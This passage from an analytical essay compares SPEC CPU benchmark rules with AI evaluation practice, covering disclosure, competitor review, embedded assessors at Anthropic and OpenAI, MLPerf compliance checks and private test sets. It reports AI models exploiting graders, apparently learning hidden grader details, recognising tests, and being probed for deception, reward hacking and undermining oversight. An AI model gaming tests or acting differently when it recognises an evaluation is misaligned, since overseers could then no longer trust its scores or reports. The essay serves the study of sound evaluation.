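| Limit on computing | None needed, since the score measures time | A fixed number of attempts and a token limit |

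Such a rule would have prohibited what Yann LeCun described at Meta, where the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks. The last row has no SPEC counterpart because a SPEC tester gains nothing by letting a program run longer, while an AI developer can often raise a score by paying for more attempts.

### Replacing the suite

By 1995 the fastest machines finished eqntott in about three seconds, so a timing error of a quarter to half a second could change the result by 8 to 17 percent. Case explained that running the program 100 times in a row would not have helped, because a small program that runs repeatedly uses the cache in an unusual way. SPEC dropped eqntott and two other programs because it could not find inputs that made them run long enough and because compiler writers had targeted them.

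SPEC also planned to mark SPEC92 results as obsolete from March 1996 and stop publishing them after September. It chose not to scale the new scores to resemble the old ones, so that a mislabelled result, such as a SPECint95 of 100 for a 100 MHz Pentium, would be obvious.

The 2026 changeover follows a similar plan. From three months after the launch, SPEC required companies submitting CPU2017 scores for its website to submit CPU 2026 scores as well. It set the end of CPU2017 submissions at six months after the launch, in early November 2026. Companies can still publish new CPU2017 results elsewhere if they say plainly that SPEC has retired the suite.

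The overlap between versions is the most useful part for AI evaluation, because when the same products have scores on both, readers can see which ones depended on the old test. The score of IBM's workstation fell 40 percent between SPEC89 and SPEC92, while Sun's fell 17 percent. Cognition found a similar split when it ran six AI models on both versions of FrontierCode.

SPEC's slow pace of replacing benchmarks is much harder to copy. Its 2006 suites lasted 11 years and its 2017 suites nine. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after about five months, and the best score on it rose by 57 points in eight months. SPEC suites last longer partly because a SPECratio has no upper limit, while a percentage stops at 100. A SPEC suite can therefore keep ranking faster machines until its programs finish too quickly to time.

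Careful preparation also takes time. MLPerf, a benchmark for AI hardware, updates its tests far more often than SPEC does, yet its organisers allow 28 weeks from planning to the submission deadline. If a new version were due every eight months, or about 35 weeks, a team that kept to this schedule would have to start on the next version almost as soon as it released the current one.

No one has the authority to retire most AI benchmarks, either. SPEC can stop publishing results on its website, but OpenAI could only stop reporting its own SWE-bench Verified scores and ask other developers to do the same.

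### Disclosure and reproducibility

A published SPEC result must include enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Testers list the hardware, the compiler version and every setting, and attach a file explaining the settings. SPEC treats a result without this file as invalid. The explanation should let a technical reader form a first opinion on whether to use the same settings in their own work.

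The compiler and other components must also be products that customers can get, under a name they would recognise, with documentation and support. The rules give the example of a compiler that often generates incorrect code and is known only by an internal code name, which would not qualify. Companies may publish estimates for unfinished products, but they must put "est." or "estimated" next to every such number.

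These rules have helped outsiders more than once. McCalpin used a published result to work out how Sun had sped up swim, and Sun's description of the compiler setting later supported his explanation. ServeTheHome could tell which Xeon results used the xalancbmk optimisation because SPEC had attached a note to each one and the results listed the compiler version.

AI developers could already disclose most of the test conditions, including the harness, prompts, tools, number of attempts and token limit, without giving away their models. They could also publish transcripts. When METR checked an older Claude model, it found two cases of grader exploitation only because another AI model read the transcripts. A rule on general availability would have kept the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick off the leaderboard, or at least required a label saying that nobody could download it.

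Repeating a test is much less useful for AI than for processors, however. Someone who doubts a SPEC score can buy the machine and the compiler, compile the program and read the resulting instructions. But rerunning GPQA on a model that has learned the answers will produce the same inflated score the developer got. An outsider needs the training data to rule out contamination. Readers of Soofi S's published data found the GPQA questions soon after its release, but the leading companies keep their training data and their models' parameters secret. They could publish figures on the overlap between training data and tests, but outsiders would have to trust these unless somebody independent could check the data.

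### Review by competitors and by resident assessors

SPEC acknowledges in its rules that it has no such inspector, and it relies on competitors instead. A committee that includes rival companies reviews each result before it appears on SPEC's website. A company can skip this review by publishing elsewhere, but any SPEC member can then demand the complete result files, which the company must supply within ten working days.

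The rules illustrate this with a fictitious Company A that advertises a score of 1,000. Its rival, Company B, requests the files and learns that A needed 50 chips. B may then tell the public that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

Review by rivals works because they have the expertise and motive to find mistakes, but it isn't thorough. Although Motorola caught Intel's faulty eqntott code within about four months, more than 2,500 results with the xalancbmk optimisation passed review over a period of up to two years.

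In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took a different approach and let in outside assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access similar to that of employees. The company said it could not publish some information because it would help malicious users or competitors, so it would let evaluators see that information and report their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR sent six people, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

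| | Reviewers | What they can see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC | Competing companies | Settings, configuration and result files | Files demanded by a member become public |
| Anthropic | Six METR staff | Employee-like access | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| OpenAI | Four organisations | Access within an agreed scope | The assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

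A developer's right to redact can keep readers from checking an evaluator's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns on its first page that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping its competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, so readers know what METR concluded and that something is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. SPEC's reviewers see less evidence than METR did, but the public can see nearly all of it.

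Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but the company under review also decides what counts as confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential. This right is a partial remedy, since readers can at least learn what the assessors could not examine.

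Critics also question how independent these evaluators are and how much access they get. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged. Companies can also decline outside testing. Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a British government institute in September, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

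The assessors are not checking leaderboard scores, either. Their questions are more important than whether a coding score is four points too high. METR's report covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

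Still, an assessor with such access could find out what outsiders can't: whether the training data contained the benchmark, how many versions of the model the developer tested before choosing one to report, and whether customers get the version that was tested. The answers are short and reveal little that a competitor could use. Rival developers could also review each other's harnesses and transcripts, much as SPEC's members review settings, without seeing any model's parameters.

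### Marking bad results without deleting them

In December 2000 Sun tested its Sun Fire 280R server. SPEC's rules gave Sun three months to ship the machine to customers in a configuration that performed within 1.75 percent of the published result. Sun did not do so, so SPEC later ruled that the result broke its rules.

SPEC kept the page but printed "Non-Compliant" across it and replaced every score with "NC". It left the description of the hardware and the compiler settings in place, and included a note with the reason and the address of a replacement result. Anyone who follows an old reference to the score finds out what happened to it.

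For xalancbmk, SPEC attached a note but left the numbers in place. That is better for researchers, since ServeTheHome needed the old numbers to see the effect of the optimisation. Blanking them out is safer for buyers, because a salesman can't then quote them. An AI leaderboard could serve both groups by removing a score from the ranking and keeping it in an archive.

The Sun case resembles that of Llama 4 Maverick, since in both a company published a score for something its customers did not have. Individual AI organisations have started to make corrections. The Soofi team withdrew its GPQA scores, and LMArena now marks some scores as provisional. But most AI scores first appear in a developer's announcement, and other companies, journalists and leaderboards copy them from there, so there is no central page where anyone could mark a score as invalid.

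SPEC can also hold its testers to its rules legally, because everyone who buys the suite accepts a licence that requires public results to follow the run rules or carry the label "estimate". Many AI benchmarks are free to download, and their makers have no comparable agreement with the companies that report scores. A benchmark's owner could gain similar control by registering the name as a trademark and allowing its use only for results that meet the rules. MLCommons does this with MLPerf, and its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to call a score "unverified" if MLCommons has not reviewed it.

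### A general-benefit test for AI

Under SPEC's Test B, an optimisation is acceptable if it makes one independent real program more than 1.75 percent faster, unless someone shows that it relies on the benchmark itself. An AI developer could similarly be required to show that whatever raised the benchmark score also helped on tasks from outside the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues have in effect run this test. Training on MuSR's murder mysteries would fail it, because the training did not improve performance on a different set of mystery stories. Training on reworded programming tasks from MBPP would pass, because it also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark.

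The MuSR result also shows that whether training passes can depend heavily on the choice of independent test. If a developer could use the unseen half of MuSR as evidence, the training would pass easily, because the score rose there too. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the tasks, ideally after training has finished.

SPEC's test requires switching one optimisation on and off, which a compiler engineer can do in minutes. An AI developer would have to train the model twice, with and without the suspect data. This is not feasible for the full training of a leading model. It is more realistic for a late stage of training or for a smaller model, although the smaller model may not react in the same way.

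Random variation is a bigger obstacle than it is for SPEC. If each version of a model answers n different questions and gets about half of them right, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of roughly

2 × √(0.5 / n)

With 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two versions' scores is 6.3 percentage points. To detect a gain of 1.75 points, the tester would need about 6,500 questions for each version. The tester would need fewer if both versions answered the same questions, but few independent benchmarks have even 1,000 good tasks, so a realistic threshold for AI would have to be several points.

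An AI version should also compare the gain elsewhere with the gain on the benchmark, which the original does not do. AI developers could report the two gains side by side. On Spiesberger and colleagues' figures, these would be 20 points against zero for the mysteries and 8 against 12 for the programming tasks, and readers could interpret them without a committee.

### MLPerf already works this way

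MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast hardware can train and run AI models. Its rules are the closest in the AI industry to SPEC's. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) describes the training benchmark as open-source and peer-reviewed.

In the main division of the contest, all companies must run a model equivalent to the same reference model. Training is scored by the time a system takes to reach a set accuracy. For running a finished model, many tests require at least 99 percent of the reference accuracy, so a company can't gain speed by letting the answers get much worse.

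The submission rules of MLPerf, in their 2024 version, make review by competitors compulsory:

1. All companies submit their code, settings and logs by the same deadline. Only the other submitters and the review committee can see them.
2. Each company must review at least one rival's submission. Over the following week it can file objections, which have to cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break.
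3. The committee tries to agree on each objection. If it can't, every submitting company has one vote, and a random number generator is the last resort for breaking a tie.
4. A company that loses has to correct its code, withdraw, or move to a division with looser rules.
5. Less than four weeks after the deadline, MLCommons publishes all results together with the code.

Companies may vote on objections to their own submissions. The rules rely on a "balance of interests" rather than on "avoiding conflict of interest", since competitors also take part. This could fail if several companies used the same dubious trick, because none of them would have a reason to object. The committee's discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

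MLPerf lets a company enter a system that is not yet on sale as a "preview", but the company must submit it again as an available product in a later round. If the later result is missing or slower, the preview result becomes invalid. This rule would suit AI developers who report scores for unreleased models. MLCommons can also change or invalidate results after publication, and its *Benchmark Suite Results* links to a public log of such changes.

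In its rules for running finished models, MLPerf bans systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently for it. It also states that an implementation "should not encode any information about the content of the input dataset". Nvidia's 3DMark03 driver would have broken the first rule and Intel's work on xalancbmk the second. Companies must also pass automatic compliance tests. According to Dell Technologies, these check that the system has the expected accuracy, is not returning saved answers, and has not been tuned to a particular seed, the number that determines the random order of the test. The organisers announce the seed only about a week before the deadline.

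MLPerf goes beyond SPEC by having auditors. Its audit guidelines let an auditor choose any of the submitted tests, or pick some at random, and repeat them on the company's own system.

All this is possible because MLPerf, like SPEC, measures only how fast a machine can do a fixed task. The model is given, and everyone knows what it should produce. If a company's software contains a check for the benchmark, a rival can point to the line of code.

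### Where AI differs from a compiler

Nobody can point to such a line in a language model. Engineers explained the jumps in eqntott and sealcrypto by reading the compiler's output, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that people can't read in this way. Many models write out their reasoning, which sometimes shows that they used remembered information. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the version of Django that had introduced a parameter the model was not supposed to have information about. But a model can also use what it has learned without including it in its written reasoning.

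For the same reason, a ban on detecting the benchmark would be hard to apply to models. A company can remove a check from a driver, but a model may recognise a test without its developer wanting it or knowing about it. Making tests look like ordinary work will be more effective than prohibiting recognition. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' ability to recognise tests as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough, and argues that assessors also need to follow a model's development. The harness, by contrast, is ordinary software, so reviewers can search it for benchmark names, stored answers and worked examples from the test.

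SPEC also measures something much simpler: how long a program takes to produce the right output. Nobody disputes that time, though people argue about what it implies for other programs. An AI score is usually meant to represent a broad ability such as programming, for which no agreed measure exists. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The scores correctly reported which fixes passed, but passing didn't mean that a fix was good enough to accept.

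No run rule can close that gap. SPEC advises buyers to test their own applications if they can, and does not claim that a standard benchmark can replace this. The advice is easier to follow with AI than with servers. A company choosing between two models can give both 50 tasks that its staff completed last year and have the same staff judge the results.

### Should AI tests be secret?

SPEC could not have kept its programs secret, because testers compile them on their own machines. AI evaluators have that option, because they can send a model the questions one at a time and keep the answers to themselves.

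The argument for secrecy is strong. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, even by accident, and models can't look up answers that aren't online. Secrecy also protects against tuning to details of the grader, such as the hidden vocal ranges that Kimi-K3.1-Pro seemed to have learned. A private copy of 3DMark also allowed UL to catch Huawei's phones gaming the benchmark.

But outsiders can't check questions they can't see. Because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were public, OpenAI could expose the broken ones and others could check its examples. A private benchmark with the same share of broken tasks might go uncorrected for years.

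Secrecy also gives a lot of power to whoever holds the questions. FrontierMath was private, but OpenAI had paid for it and could see most of the solutions, and its competitors didn't know this. Even an honest operator exposes the questions with each test, because they are sent to the computers of the company that runs the model. After a few rounds, the operator is relying on the company's promise not to keep them.

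Private sets are also often small, because good questions are expensive. If a model solves half of 50 reserved problems, the margin of error is about 14 points in either direction. A set that small could reveal that a model had memorised most of the public questions, but not that its score was 5 points too high.

The most promising design combines public and private questions. An evaluator writes one large pool of questions, publishes a random half and keeps the other half private. Developers and critics can examine the public half for flaws, which will probably be about as common in the private half. Every model then gets a score on each half. Because the halves are equally difficult, a much higher score on the public half suggests that the developer or the model has had too much practice on it. This makes the near-copy test a routine part of the benchmark. The design would miss a model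 that has trained on similar questions, as in the MuSR experiment, because that model would do equally well on both halves.

After the private half has been in use for a while, the evaluator can publish it, let outsiders check the old results, and write a new one. The main practical objection is that repeating this takes a lot of work. For GSM1k, people wrote 2,108 school arithmetic problems to get 1,205 usable ones, and programming tasks that take a skilled person a day are much harder to write and check.
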